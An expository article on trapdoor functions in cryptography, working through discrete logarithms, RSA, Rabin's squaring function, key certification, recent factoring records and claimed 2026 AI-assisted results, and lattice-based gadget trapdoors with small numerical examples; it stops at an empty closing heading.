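# Trapdoor Functions and Secret Knowledge Between Producer and Checker

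## What a trapdoor function is

A trapdoor function is a function that anyone can compute quickly but nobody can feasibly reverse without a piece of secret information, called the trapdoor. Trapdoor functions underlie public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange private messages over an open network and sign electronic documents so that others can confirm who signed them. The term comes from *New Directions in Cryptography* (Diffie and Hellman, 1976), which compares the trapdoor to the combination of a lock. Someone who knows the combination can open in seconds a lock that would take a good locksmith hours. The advantage comes from knowing the secret rather than from skill, so someone who forgets it is no better off than anybody else.

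### Definitions

"Quickly" and "feasibly" need exact meanings. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the length n of its input, such as n² or n³. It may make random choices. A probability is negligible if, for every polynomial in the key length, it is smaller than one over that polynomial once the key is long enough. For a key of length n, 1/2ⁿ is negligible but 1/n¹⁰ is not. The two definitions are compatible because an attacker with a negligible chance of success still has only a negligible chance after a polynomial number of tries.

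A function f is one-way if an efficient algorithm can compute f(x) for every x, but any efficient algorithm given f(x) for a random x of length n has only a negligible chance of finding a preimage, meaning some x′, not necessarily x itself, with f(x′) = f(x). Diffie and Hellman stressed that finding any preimage must be hard, because mathematicians also call a function non-invertible when several inputs share one output, and that property gives no protection. For example, a function that sends every input to the same value destroys all information about x, yet every guess at a preimage is correct. The definition uses a random x because a problem with only a few hard cases that nobody can locate is no use in cryptography.

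A trapdoor function is a one-way function generated together with a secret that makes inversion easy. The cryptographer Dan Boneh sets it out as a triple of efficient algorithms; the following is the scheme of Boneh, in *Public Key Encryption from trapdoor permutations*:

- **Generate.** A randomised algorithm G outputs a pair: a public key pk and a trapdoor sk.
- **Compute.** An algorithm F takes pk and an input x and returns F(pk, x).
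- **Invert.** An algorithm F⁻¹ takes sk and an output and recovers the input, so that F⁻¹(sk, F(pk, x)) = x for every x.

The function must also be secure, meaning that any efficient algorithm given pk and F(pk, x) for a random x, but not sk, has only a negligible chance of finding x. Strictly speaking, this defines a family of functions, one for each key. A family is needed because a single fixed function would have a fixed trapdoor, which an attacker's program could contain. If each function in the family maps a set one-to-one onto itself, cryptographers call the family a trapdoor permutation.

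Every condition except security is easy to satisfy. Diffie and Hellman gave an example that they called useless. The sender enciphers a message of n bits by multiplying it by an invertible n-by-n matrix of bits, which serves as the public key. The inverse matrix is the trapdoor, and its owner can build the two matrices together from simple row operations. Enciphering takes about n² operations, but inverting the matrix from scratch takes only about n³, so the attacker works at most n times as hard as the legitimate user. To make the attacker work a million times as hard, the message block would have to be about a million bits long.

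### Powers of 2 modulo 23

A better candidate for a one-way function comes from arithmetic modulo a prime, in which one keeps only the remainder after division by that prime. Modulo 23, the powers of 2 run as follows:

| Exponent x | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2ˣ mod 23 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 9 | 18 | 13 | 3 | 6 | 12 | 1 |

The powers of 2 modulo 23 return to 1 at exponent 11 and then repeat, so 2 has order 11. These eleven values form a finite group because multiplying or dividing any two of them modulo 23 gives one of the eleven. In such a group, the discrete logarithm of g^x to the base g is the exponent x. The discrete logarithm of 13 to the base 2 is 7.

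Repeated squaring makes it quick to go from exponent to remainder, even when the exponent is huge. For 2⁷, squaring 2 gives 4, squaring again gives 16, and 16 × 4 × 2 = 128, which leaves a remainder of 13. Going from remainder back to exponent is harder. Ordinary powers of 2 grow steadily, so one can find an exponent by guessing and checking whether each guess is too high or too low. That method fails here because the remainders in the table rise and fall irregularly.

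This toy example only shows the mechanics, since anyone can invert the function by reading the table. Diffie and Hellman, to whom their Stanford colleague John Gill had suggested the function, estimated that with a 200-bit prime, computing it would take at most 400 multiplications, while inverting it would take about 10³⁰ operations with the best algorithm then known. Twelve years later, in *The First Ten Years of Public-Key Cryptography*, Diffie (1988) gave about the same number of operations for inverting it with a 1,000-bit prime. Number theorists had found faster methods in the meantime, so the primes had to be larger to keep inversion as difficult.

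Exponentiation of this kind has no known general trapdoor. Someone who picks 7 and publishes 13 knows the discrete logarithm of 13 only because they started with it. Given a value that somebody else computed modulo a large prime, they would find its logarithm as hard to compute as anyone else would. A trapdoor is more useful than a stock of known answers because it lets its holder invert outputs they have never seen.

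### Finding is hard, checking is easy

To check the claim that 7 is the discrete logarithm of 13 to base 2 modulo 23, a checker raises 2 to the power 7, reduces the result modulo 23, and compares it with 13. The same test works for every one-way function at every size, since a checker can always run the function forward on the proposed preimage. With a trapdoor function, finding the preimage is hard for anyone who doesn't have the trapdoor.

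Checking becomes hard when the claim concerns something that stays hidden. Take the claim that the exponent behind 13 is odd. It supplies no exponent to try. There is no shortcut in this group either, because a person who could always tell odd from even exponents could recover the whole exponent, as follows. If the exponent is odd, divide the value by 2, which lowers the exponent by one. Then take the square root within the group, which halves it. (Raising to the sixth power does this, since 2 × 6 leaves 1 on division by 11.) Starting from 13, the answers run:

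1. Odd. Dividing by 2 gives 18, and the square root of 18 is 8.
2. Odd. Dividing by 2 gives 4, and the square root of 4 is 2.
3. Odd. Dividing by 2 gives 1, whose exponent is 0, and the procedure stops.

Three odd results give 111 in binary, which is 7. At realistic sizes, checking this one-bit claim without help is therefore about as hard as computing the discrete logarithm itself. The person who knows the exponent can show whether the claim is true by revealing the exponent, but then it is no longer secret.

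### Three places for the secret

Who can deceive whom depends on whether the secret belongs to the party who produces an output, the party who checks it, or the party who chose the public constants that everyone else uses.

In early identification systems, the checker held the secret key. Diffie describes work that began in 1952, in which a group under Horst Feistel at the Air Force Cambridge Research Center designed a way for radars to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones. The radar sends a random challenge, the aircraft returns it in encrypted form, and the radar checks the reply with its own copy of the key. An eavesdropper gains nothing by recording replies, since no challenge repeats. But an enemy who captures a radar learns the key and can fool every other radar that uses it.

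Roger Needham of Cambridge University designed a computer password scheme in which the checker holds no secret. The computer stores only f(password), for a one-way function f, and applies f to whatever the user types, so stealing the stored values no longer helps a thief. But the user must send the actual password each time, and anyone who intercepts it once can use it again. Diffie wanted protection against both theft and interception. He reasoned that the checker would have to ask questions that it could not answer itself but whose answers it could judge. A trapdoor function makes this possible. The checker sends a random output of the function, only the owner of the secret trapdoor can return the preimage, and anyone can check that preimage by applying the function to it.

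Whoever chooses the public constants is the least visible of the three. Diffie and Hellman warned of a "trap-door cipher", which resists everyone except the person who designed it. The designer could sell it to a client, read the client's messages, and keep a reputation for building secure systems. They saw little evidence that such ciphers existed, but advised readers to bear the possibility in mind when accepting a cryptosystem from a potential opponent. They also considered what happens if the designer loses the trapdoor. An easy way to invert the function still exists, but nobody can find it, so the function is one-way in practice. A client who has only the cipher cannot tell whether the designer still has the trapdoor.

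### Provers and verifiers

In cryptography, a prover makes a claim and a verifier checks it. A witness is the secret information that makes the claim true and easy to check. If the claim is that 6,895,601 has a factor between 1,000 and 2,000, then 1,931 is a witness, and the verifier can check it with one division.

A checking procedure should have two properties. Completeness means that the verifier accepts true claims by an honest prover. Soundness means that the verifier rejects false claims, except with small probability. A protocol by Nicholas Hopper and Manuel Blum has both properties, and *Open questions* (Corrigan-Gibbs and Kalai, 2024) presents it as one that a person might run with pencil and paper. The prover and verifier share a secret key, as in Feistel's radar. The key is a list of about 4,096 bits, and the prover claims to know it. In each round the verifier sends a random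 list of the same length. The prover counts the positions where both the key and the random list have a 1, and replies with 0 for an even count or 1 for an odd one, but deliberately gives the wrong reply one time in ten. These errors keep an eavesdropper from solving for the key by ordinary algebra. After 1,000 rounds the verifier accepts if at least 800 replies were right. An honest prover gets about 900 right and a guesser about 500, so the verifier is extremely unlikely to reject an honest prover or accept a guesser.

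In the technical sense, a proof is sound against any prover, while an argument is sound only against provers with limited computing power. Diffie and Hellman pointed out that the public information in a public-key system always determines the secret information uniquely within a finite set. A prover with unlimited time could therefore search the set, find the trapdoor and pass as its owner. If soundness depends on the prover being unable to invert a trapdoor function, the verifier has an argument rather than a proof.

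### Origin in the 1970s

Diffie dates the discovery to May 1975 and traces it to the problems of how strangers can agree on a secret key and how a digital message, which anyone can copy perfectly, can carry a signature. A trapdoor function would solve both, but he and Hellman had no convincing example of one when they published. They did have a method of key agreement that needs no trapdoor, which Hellman had found in May 1976. In the toy group, Alice picks 3 and announces 2³ = 8, while Bob picks 7 and announces 2⁷ = 13. Alice computes 13³ and Bob computes 8⁷. Both get 12, the value of 2²¹ in this group. An eavesdropper who has heard only 8 and 13 seems to need a discrete logarithm to find it.

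British government cryptographers had already made these discoveries in secret. James Ellis worked at CESG, the communications-security arm of the intelligence agency GCHQ. He recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that he had shared the general view that secure communication required the two parties to share a secret beforehand. He changed his mind after reading a wartime Bell Telephone report, which proposed that the person receiving a call add noise to the line and subtract it afterwards. This requires no shared secret because the recipient takes part in the masking. In 1970 Ellis showed that encryption could work the same way in principle, with look-up tables too large to build in practice. Cocks (1973), in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'*, gave a workable version. The recipient multiplies two secret primes and sends out the product, which an interceptor must apparently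 factor to read the replies. Ellis regarded this as a special case of RSA, the system that Rivest, Shamir and Adleman devised independently in 1977. Another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, also found the key agreement of Alice and Bob. GCHQ officially disclosed the work only in 1997, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*.

### No proof that trapdoor functions exist

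Nobody has proved that trapdoor functions exist, or even that one-way functions do. A proof of either would settle the famous open question of whether P, the class of problems that efficient algorithms can solve, equals NP, the class whose solutions efficient algorithms can check. If P = NP, every candidate one-way function would be easy to invert, because preimages are easy to check. Corrigan-Gibbs and Kalai explain that P ≠ NP would not be enough to establish that one-way functions exist, because it guarantees only that hard cases exist. A one-way function needs problems that are hard on most inputs and that someone can generate together with their solutions.

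*A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (Impagliazzo, 1995) illustrates the gap with a story about a schoolteacher, Professor Grouse, who wants to humiliate the young Gauss by setting a problem that Gauss cannot solve and then showing the class the answer. If P = NP, Grouse cannot succeed. If there are many hard problems but no one-way functions, he can set a problem that Gauss cannot solve, but he cannot produce the answer either. With a one-way function f, he succeeds by picking x, computing f(x), and asking Gauss for a preimage. With public-key cryptography, he and a favourite pupil can also talk aloud in class and agree on a problem that they can both solve but Gauss cannot, even though he hears every word.

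That last step may need more than one-way functions. Another open problem that Corrigan-Gibbs and Kalai list is whether any one-way function is enough for two strangers to agree on a key. In the best general method, which goes back to Ralph Merkle's student work in the 1970s, the honest parties need about n steps and an eavesdropper needs about n² to find the key. No protocol that treats the one-way function as a black box can do substantially better.

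Confidence in the candidate trapdoor functions is therefore empirical. In *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field*, Williamson (1974) conceded that his system was secure only as long as no one discovered a good algorithm for breaking it, and added that any encryption method must depend on a similar condition. Impagliazzo saw no theoretical reason why factoring or discrete logarithms should be hard. He gave some weight to twenty years of failure to find a fast method, but those years had also brought vastly better algorithms, and one of the earliest recommended key sizes had just been broken. Peter Shor had also shown in 1994 that a quantum computer could solve both problems efficiently.

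## Trapdoors from factoring: RSA and Rabin

Multiplying two large primes is quick, but recovering them from their product seems infeasible. RSA and Rabin's squaring function both use this difference to create a trapdoor. The public key contains a product N = pq, and whoever knows the primes p and q can invert the function. Inverting Rabin's function is provably as hard as factoring N. RSA is the one in wide use, but nobody has found such a proof for it.

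### RSA with small numbers

RSA raises its input to a fixed public power e and keeps the remainder modulo N. Take p = 61 and q = 53, so that N = 3233, and let e = 17. To encrypt the message 65, the sender squares repeatedly, reducing modulo 3233 each time:

| Power of 65 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder mod 3233 | 65 | 992 | 1232 | 1547 | 789 |

Since 17 = 16 + 1, the last step is 789 × 65 = 51,285, which leaves 2790. That is the encrypted message.

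The owner of the key undoes this with a second exponent, d. By Fermat's little theorem, if a prime p does not divide x, then x to the power p − 1 is 1 modulo p. Adding 60 to an exponent therefore changes nothing modulo 61, and adding 52 changes nothing modulo 53. The owner needs a d for which 17d is one more than a multiple of both 60 and 52, and so of their least common multiple, 780. Euclid's algorithm quickly gives d = 413, and 17 × 413 = 7021 = 9 × 780 + 1.

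Raising 2790 to the power 413 amounts to raising 65 to the power 7021. The result agrees with 65 modulo 61 and modulo 53, and so it agrees with 65 modulo 3233. The same holds for every other input, including multiples of 61 or 53, so RSA with these values is a trapdoor permutation. (Textbooks often use 60 × 52 = 3120 in place of 780 and arrive at d = 2753, which works equally well.)

An outsider who knows only 3233 and 17 cannot compute d this way without first finding 60 and 52, which requires the factors. Conversely, anyone who learns d can factor N. Here 17 × 413 − 1 = 7020, half of which is 3510. Dividing 3³⁵¹⁰ by 3233 leaves a remainder of 794, and dividing 794² by 3233 leaves 1. So 794² − 1 = 793 × 795 is a multiple of 3233. Neither 793 nor 795 is a multiple of 3233, so each must be divisible by one of the two primes, and the greatest common divisor of 793 and 3233 is 61. Some starting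 numbers fail (2 does here), but a few random choices are enough, with further halving of the exponent where necessary.

Finding d is therefore as hard as factoring. But an eavesdropper who wants to read one message needs only the 17th root of 2790 modulo 3233, and might find it without learning d or the factors. For large, well-chosen keys, nobody has found such a shortcut or proved that none exists. Anyone who relies on RSA assumes that taking these roots is hard, which may be a stronger assumption than assuming that factoring is hard.

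### Rabin's squaring function

Michael Rabin published a function in 1978 that closes this gap. It squares its input modulo N. With N = 77 = 7 × 11, the inputs 10, 32, 45 and 67 all give 23. To find them, the holder of the factors works modulo each prime separately. The number 23 leaves 2 modulo 7, where its square roots are 3 and 4, and it leaves 1 modulo 11, where its square roots are 1 and 10. Each combination of the two gives one root modulo 77:

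| Root of 23 | Remainder mod 7 | Remainder mod 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 10 |
| 32 | 4 | 10 |
| 45 | 3 | 1 |
| 67 | 4 | 1 |

The roots 10 and 67 are negatives of each other modulo 77, since they add up to 77, and so are 32 and 45. Anyone who has two roots that are not negatives of each other can factor 77. For example, the difference between 32² and 10² is (32 − 10)(32 + 10) = 22 × 42, which is a multiple of 77 although neither 22 nor 42 is. The greatest common divisor of 22 and 77 is 11, one of the factors.

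This yields the proof. Suppose that someone has an efficient program that finds a square root modulo N. They can factor N as follows:

1. Pick a random x and compute c = x² mod N.
2. Run the program on c to get some y with y² = c modulo N.
3. If y is neither x nor −x modulo N, compute the greatest common divisor of x − y and N.

The program receives only c, and each of the four roots of c was equally likely to be x. Whichever root it returns therefore has an even chance of being one of the two that let step 3 produce a prime factor, so two rounds are enough on average. Even a program that succeeds on only one input in a thousand would factor N in about 2,000 rounds. So if factoring is infeasible, inverting Rabin's function is infeasible too.

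The argument fails for RSA because RSA is one-to-one. Someone who picks x, computes its 17th power and asks for the 17th root gets back x, which they already had.

Manuel Blum and Hugh Williams found a way to make squaring one-to-one while keeping the proof. They required both primes to leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, as 7 and 11 do, and restricted the inputs to squares modulo N. Of the four square roots of 23 modulo 77, only 67 is allowed, because it equals 12² modulo 77. With these restrictions, squaring is a trapdoor permutation. The factoring algorithm still works because whoever runs it can pick x from outside the restricted set.

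### Answering inversion requests

The proof also describes an attack. If the owner of a Rabin key returns a square root of any number a stranger sends, the stranger can run the three steps with the owner in place of the program, and will probably have the factors within a few rounds. Always returning the same kind of root, such as 67 in the example, doesn't prevent this, because the stranger chose x at random. In Diffie's identification idea, the checker sends a challenge and the owner returns its preimage. If they used Rabin's function and the checker could choose the challenge, a dishonest checker could therefore learn the owner's key.

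One defence is to accept only inputs with a recognisable pattern, such as numbers whose last 64 bits repeat the 64 before them. The owner then returns only a root that has the pattern, so a stranger who starts from a patterned x learns nothing new. But this also invalidates the proof, because a program that returns only patterned roots would almost never supply the second, unrelated root that the factoring algorithm needs.

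No comparably easy attack exists for RSA, but a keyholder who answers every request can still make inverting it much easier than factoring the key. Researchers at UC San Diego and Inria in France have described an attack on "raw" RSA, in which the keyholder applies the secret exponent to whatever number arrives. The attacker sends many requests, often billions, and then combines the answers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography*, this lowers the estimated work from 2⁸⁰ to 2⁶⁵ operations for a 1024-bit key and from 2¹¹² to 2⁹⁰ for a 2048-bit key. The paper had not yet passed peer review, though the researchers had tried the attack on commercial security hardware. Root.cz's *RSA je méně bezpečná, než se myslelo* gives a figure of 1,380 processor-years for a 1024-bit key, compared with half a million to a million for factoring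 it.

The usual protection is padding, fixed or random data that the keyholder adds before applying the secret exponent. In November 2026, Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with the same two institutions, found that fixed padding does not make forgery harder once an attacker controls about half of the block that the keyholder signs, according to *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site ixbt.com. The work concerned 1024-bit keys, which are already obsolete, and did not threaten keys of 2048 bits or more.

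### Certifying a public key

The exponent 17 worked because it shares no factor with p − 1 = 60 or q − 1 = 52. If the owner had published e = 3, which divides 60, no suitable d would exist. Cubing modulo 3233 sends 65, 2079 and 2980 all to 3053, while 2 has no cube root. Only about a third of the possible outputs have a preimage. Rabin's function also fails to be one-to-one, because its exponent, 2, divides both p − 1 and q − 1.

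An honest owner would notice the mistake on trying to compute d. A dishonest one might publish such a key on purpose. If other people treat 3053 as a sealed record of one particular number, the owner can open it as 65 or as 2079, whichever turns out to be convenient. Outsiders who do not know p and q have no efficient general way to tell whether e shares a factor with p − 1 or q − 1. (The toy key does give itself away. Since 3233 leaves 2 on division by 3, one of its two primes must leave 1.)

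The simplest remedy is to require e to be a prime larger than N. Such an e cannot divide p − 1 or q − 1, and anyone can test whether it is prime. But exponents that long make the public operation slow, so in practice people prefer small ones such as 65,537.

With a small exponent e, the owner can act as a prover by returning an e-th root of each random number modulo N it receives as a challenge. The verifier checks each root by raising it to the power e. If e shares a prime factor r with p − 1 or q − 1, at most about one number in r has an e-th root. For an odd e, r is at least 3, so a cheating owner has at most about a one-in-three chance of answering each challenge, and the chance of passing 81 challenges is about 1 in 2¹²⁸. When e is 65,537, which is prime, r must also be 65,537, and eight challenges give the same assurance.

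Two further checks guard against badly formed values of N. The verifier first divides N by small primes to rule them out as factors. The owner then finds N-th roots modulo N for another batch of challenges. If some large prime divided N twice, hardly any numbers would have such a root, and the owner would fail at once. These checks don't prove that N has exactly two prime factors, but the function can be a permutation without that.

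The procedure requires the owner to answer inversion requests. If the verifier could choose them freely, he could submit an intercepted message and have the owner decrypt it. To prevent this, both sides can derive the requests from the public key with a hash function, a public procedure that scrambles its input into random-looking numbers. The answers then reveal nothing, because anyone can produce a random number together with its e-th root by picking the root first and raising it to the power e.

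### The largest numbers factored

The security of a properly formed key still depends on the difficulty of factoring N. The best public evidence of this difficulty comes from the RSA challenge numbers, which date from 1991. Some are named for their number of decimal digits and others for their number of bits.

| Number | Bits | Date | Reported effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-240 | 795 | December 2019 | 35 million hours, including a discrete logarithm of the same size |
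| RSA-250 | 829 | Early 2020 | 2,700 core-years |
| RSA-260 | 862 | September 2026 | About 4,900 GPU-days |
| RSA-896 | 896 | September 2026 | About 10 days on thousands of chips |

The figures for the first two come from *New Record Set for Cracking Encryption Keys* and *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020). The 2019 computation also let the team directly compare factoring with computing discrete logarithms modulo a prime. Researchers had thought discrete logarithms were at least ten times harder than factoring at the same size, but the team found they were about three times harder.

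AI systems helped set both 2026 records. Eric Lu of Cognition factored RSA-260 with the general number field sieve, the standard method for large numbers, and AI coding agents helped him move the work onto graphics processors. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026) gives an estimated cost of $414,000 and a tenfold saving in the most expensive stage, which came from better engineering of a known algorithm. The record appears to be RSA-896, which Anthropic engineer Steve Weis factored with help from Claude, according to The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge*.

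These are practical breaks, and anyone can verify them by multiplying the two primes and comparing the product with the original number. They are still a long way from breaking the 2048-bit keys that protect websites. Cook, in *New RSA number factored*, equates an 862-bit key with a security level of 74 bits, or about 2⁷⁴ operations. The figure usually quoted for a 2048-bit key is 2¹¹² operations, which is 2³⁸, or roughly 270 billion, times as much work.

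A large quantum computer running Shor's algorithm would make factoring fast, and estimates of the necessary size have fallen. In 2019 Craig Gidney of Google and Martin Ekerå estimated that factoring a 2048-bit number would take 20 million noisy quantum bits. In May 2025 Gidney lowered this to under a million, with a running time of less than a week. No such machine exists yet, but Daniel Gardham of the University of Surrey, in WSVN's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems*, describes one as "not so far away". American and British authorities want organisations to switch to quantum-resistant encryption by the start of 2031.

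### Asymptotic claims in autumn 2026

Other results describe how running time grows as inputs become arbitrarily large. Such a result can overturn a theory without making any key in use easier to break.

In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of its models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi had proposed some 25 years earlier. It concerns the problem of setting n on/off switches to satisfy a list of rules, each of which mentions at most three switches. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ steps. According to the hypothesis, every algorithm needs at least 2 to the power δn steps, for some fixed δ > 0. In its preprint, OpenAI claims an algorithm whose exponent is at most a constant times n · log log n / √(log n), which falls below δn for every fixed δ > 0 once n is large enough.

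In *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, Dias and Lima (2026) assume the proof is correct and calculate how large a puzzle must be before it helps. If the hidden constant were 3, the general bound would beat trying every setting only for puzzles with more than about 10¹²⁶ switches. For puzzles with a limited number of rules per switch, they worked out the constants in the sharper proof, which guarantees no gain until the number of switches and rules has more than a billion binary digits. Nobody could write down a puzzle that large.

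Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT were helping to organise an independent review of the claims. Impagliazzo told The Standard (2026) that the result poses no security threat now but that extensions might one day require stronger encryption. Even a correct proof would have little direct effect on factoring. One can express a factoring problem as switches and rules, but the known methods of multiplication require more switches than N has bits. The number field sieve is also already subexponential, meaning its running time grows more slowly than 2 to the power of any fixed fraction of the number of bits.

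The consequences could be larger for elliptic curves. Elliptic-curve cryptography uses discrete logarithms in a group of points on a curve, and no subexponential method of computing them was known for curves in general. That is why a 256-bit curve such as P-256 could replace much longer RSA keys. In late October Akshima, Eike Kiltz and colleagues in Bochum posted a preprint that builds on the refutation. For a curve over a b-bit prime field, they claim a running time of 2 to the power of a constant times b / (log b)^(1/4). The preprint gives no concrete running time for P-256, and Root.cz noted that it had not been reviewed and that nobody had publicly recovered a private key with the method. With a constant of 1 and logarithms to base 2, the formula gives about 2¹⁵² operations for P-256, more than the 2¹²⁸ that older methods need. The new method would be faster at that size only if the constant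 were below about 0.84.

There were also rumours of a stronger result than any in these papers. On 24 November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he had heard that OpenAI and Anthropic could factor in polynomial time. He later struck the comment out and asked people not to cite it as confirmation, according to *OpenAI и Anthropic заподозрили во взломе RSA* (2026). Neither company has published such an algorithm. The factoring results that Google Research released on 25 November concern subexponential methods and do not break RSA. The cryptographic finding that Anthropic announced on 30 November was a theoretical weakness in lattice-based encryption, as Metz explains in *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer*.

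### The government statements of 2 December 2026

Two days later the US government disclosed that AI companies had made further discoveries. The NSA (2026), the American signals-intelligence agency, advised owners, operators and vendors of national security systems to immediately accelerate their move to post-quantum cryptography, which should resist both quantum and ordinary computers. In a joint statement with the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the NSA confirmed that US companies had recently disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, but the agencies did not name the systems, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026). In its own release, the NSA called the discoveries, together with quantum computing, a "significant threat", while the three agencies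 judged in the joint statement that they "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", as quoted in CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

The two assessments are compatible if the attack is expensive and so useful only against valuable targets. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, works from that assumption in *Accelerating our post-quantum transition*. It did not know the details, but understood that there had been a substantial advance in attacking at least one widely used public-key system with ordinary computers. It assumed that well-resourced states might now be able to break that system. Where post-quantum encryption is unavailable, Mozilla plans to favour the curve P-384 over two smaller common curves, one of which is P-256. It does not believe that P-384 or 4096-bit RSA is at immediate risk.

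A US official told the Wall Street Journal that the warning did not concern Anthropic's published finding, but would not say which companies had come forward. Hindustan Times carries the report as *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. Root.cz suggests the Bochum preprint might explain the concern about P-256, but this is a guess based on which curves the NSA still recommends.

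Organisations have had to act on a claim they cannot examine. The internet company Cloudflare moved its migration deadline from 2029 to 2027, citing "new information", as WSVN reports. Organisations are hurrying partly because adversaries can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once they have a method. The companies making the claim could give outsiders firmer evidence, which anyone could check quickly, without publishing their methods. A company that can factor 2048-bit numbers could release the factors of an unsolved challenge number, and one that can break P-256 could publish the discrete logarithm of a point someone else chose at random.

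## Trapdoors from lattices

A large quantum computer would break both RSA and discrete-logarithm systems, so their replacements need different trapdoors. Most of these have so far come from lattices. A lattice trapdoor is a set of vectors, or a matrix, with small entries. Hiding one in a public key has proved easier than using it repeatedly without revealing it.

### Good and bad bases

A lattice is the set of all sums of whole-number multiples of some fixed vectors, which form a basis of the lattice. The vectors (4, 1) and (−1, 3) generate a slanted grid in the plane. It contains (7, 5), for example, which is twice the first vector plus the second. The vectors (10, 9) and (13, 13) generate the same grid, although they are longer and nearly parallel.

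The choice of basis matters to someone who wants the lattice point nearest to a given target, such as (8, 5). A simple method is to write the target as a combination of the basis vectors and round the coefficients to whole numbers:

| Basis | Coefficients of (8, 5) | Rounded | Lattice point | Distance from (8, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1), (−1, 3) | 2.23, 0.92 | 2, 1 | (7, 5) | 1 |
| (10, 9), (13, 13) | 3, −1.69 | 3, −2 | (4, 1) | 5.66 |

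Rounding shifts the answer by up to half of each basis vector, so it works well when the vectors are short and close to perpendicular. In two dimensions, a procedure like Euclid's algorithm quickly turns a bad basis into a good one. In several hundred dimensions, the best known methods of finding a good enough basis take exponential time. The owner of a key can therefore publish a bad basis and keep a good one as the trapdoor. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Halevi proposed such a system, GGH, in 1997.

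### Learning with errors

Most current lattice cryptography describes the same task with equations. Take a modulus q and a public matrix A with n rows and m columns of random numbers modulo q. The function takes a secret row s of n numbers and a row e of m small random errors, and returns

f(s, e) = sA + e mod q.

Learning with errors (LWE), which Oded Regev introduced in 2005, is the problem of recovering s from A and sA + e. The grid above, whose points are the multiples of (1, 10) modulo 13, gives a tiny case. With A = (1, 10), the secret 7 and the errors (1, 0) produce (8, 70), or (8, 5) modulo 13. Finding the secret means finding the nearby lattice point (7, 5).

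Without the errors, the problem would be easy. Patton and Schwabe (2025) start their tutorial, *Prepping for post-quantum*, with a key exchange that uses plain matrix multiplication, which they warn is insecure. An eavesdropper can solve the equations by elimination, cancelling one unknown at a time. Each step multiplies an equation by some number modulo q and adds it to another. If the equations contain errors, this multiplies the errors too. With q = 3329, the modulus in the encryption standard ML-KEM, a few steps spread the errors over the whole range of values, so elimination no longer recovers the unknowns.

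Regev also proved that an efficient algorithm for random LWE problems would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for approximating certain lattice problems, even in the hardest cases. This partly closes the gap that Impagliazzo's schoolteacher faced, because it guarantees that random LWE problems are hard if the hardest cases of those lattice problems are. No comparable theorem supports RSA. But Regev's guarantee still depends on the assumption that the hardest cases are hard, and his theorem describes how difficulty grows with n, not how strong a particular key is.

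### The gadget trapdoor

LWE by itself gives a one-way function. In 2012, Daniele Micciancio and Chris Peikert published a simple way to add a trapdoor. Their method begins with a matrix G, often called the gadget, for which anyone can remove the errors.

Modulo 16, with a single secret number, the gadget is G = (1, 2, 4, 8). If s = 13, then sG is (13, 10, 4, 8), and the errors (1, −1, 0, 1) turn it into (14, 9, 4, 9). The decoder reads the binary digits of s from the last value to the first. The last value is 8s plus an error, and 8s is 8 modulo 16 if s is odd and 0 if it is even. Since 9 is nearer to 8, s is odd. Each earlier value depends on one more digit. Once the decoder has subtracted the contribution of the digits it already knows, what remains is again 0 or 8 plus an error:

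| Multiple of s | Received | Known digits contribute | Remainder | Nearer to | New digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8s | 9 | 0 | 9 | 8 | ones: 1 |
| 4s | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | twos: 0 |
| 2s | 9 | 2 | 7 | 8 | fours: 1 |
| s | 14 | 5 | 9 | 8 | eights: 1 |

The digits give 1 + 4 + 8 = 13. The method works as long as every error is smaller than 4, a quarter of the modulus. For a longer secret, G contains a separate copy of (1, 2, 4, 8) for each entry, and the decoder recovers the entries one by one.

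To hide the gadget, the owner picks a random matrix B and a secret matrix R with small entries, and publishes

A = [B | G − BR],

which means the columns of B followed by those of G − BR. Multiplying A by R stacked on top of the identity matrix gives BR + G − BR = G. The owner can apply the same multiplication to an output sA + e, which turns it into sG plus new errors. These are combinations of the old ones with small coefficients, so they remain small if R is small.

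Suppose that B = (5, 11) and that R has the rows (1, 0, 1, −1) and (0, 1, −1, 0). Then BR = (5, 11, −6, −5), and A comes out as (5, 11, 12, 7, 10, 13) modulo 16. With s = 13 and errors (0, −1, 1, 0, −1, 1), the function returns (1, 14, 13, 11, 1, 10). The owner multiplies this by the stacked matrix as follows:

- first plus third value: 1 + 13 = 14
- second plus fourth: 14 + 11 = 25, which leaves 9
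- first minus second plus fifth: 1 − 14 + 1 = −12, which leaves 4
- sixth minus first: 10 − 1 = 9

These are the four values decoded above, so s = 13. Subtracting 13A from the output recovers the errors. Anyone told that s = 13 can do the same subtraction and confirm that only small numbers remain.

In the toy case an outsider could try all sixteen secrets. At realistic sizes the matrix looks random to an outsider, because each column of BR is a sum of columns of B with small coefficients, and such sums are almost uniformly distributed when B has enough columns. A truly random matrix almost certainly has a suitable R too, but nobody knows it, whereas the owner knows R only because they chose it before A.

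### How signatures can reveal the trapdoor

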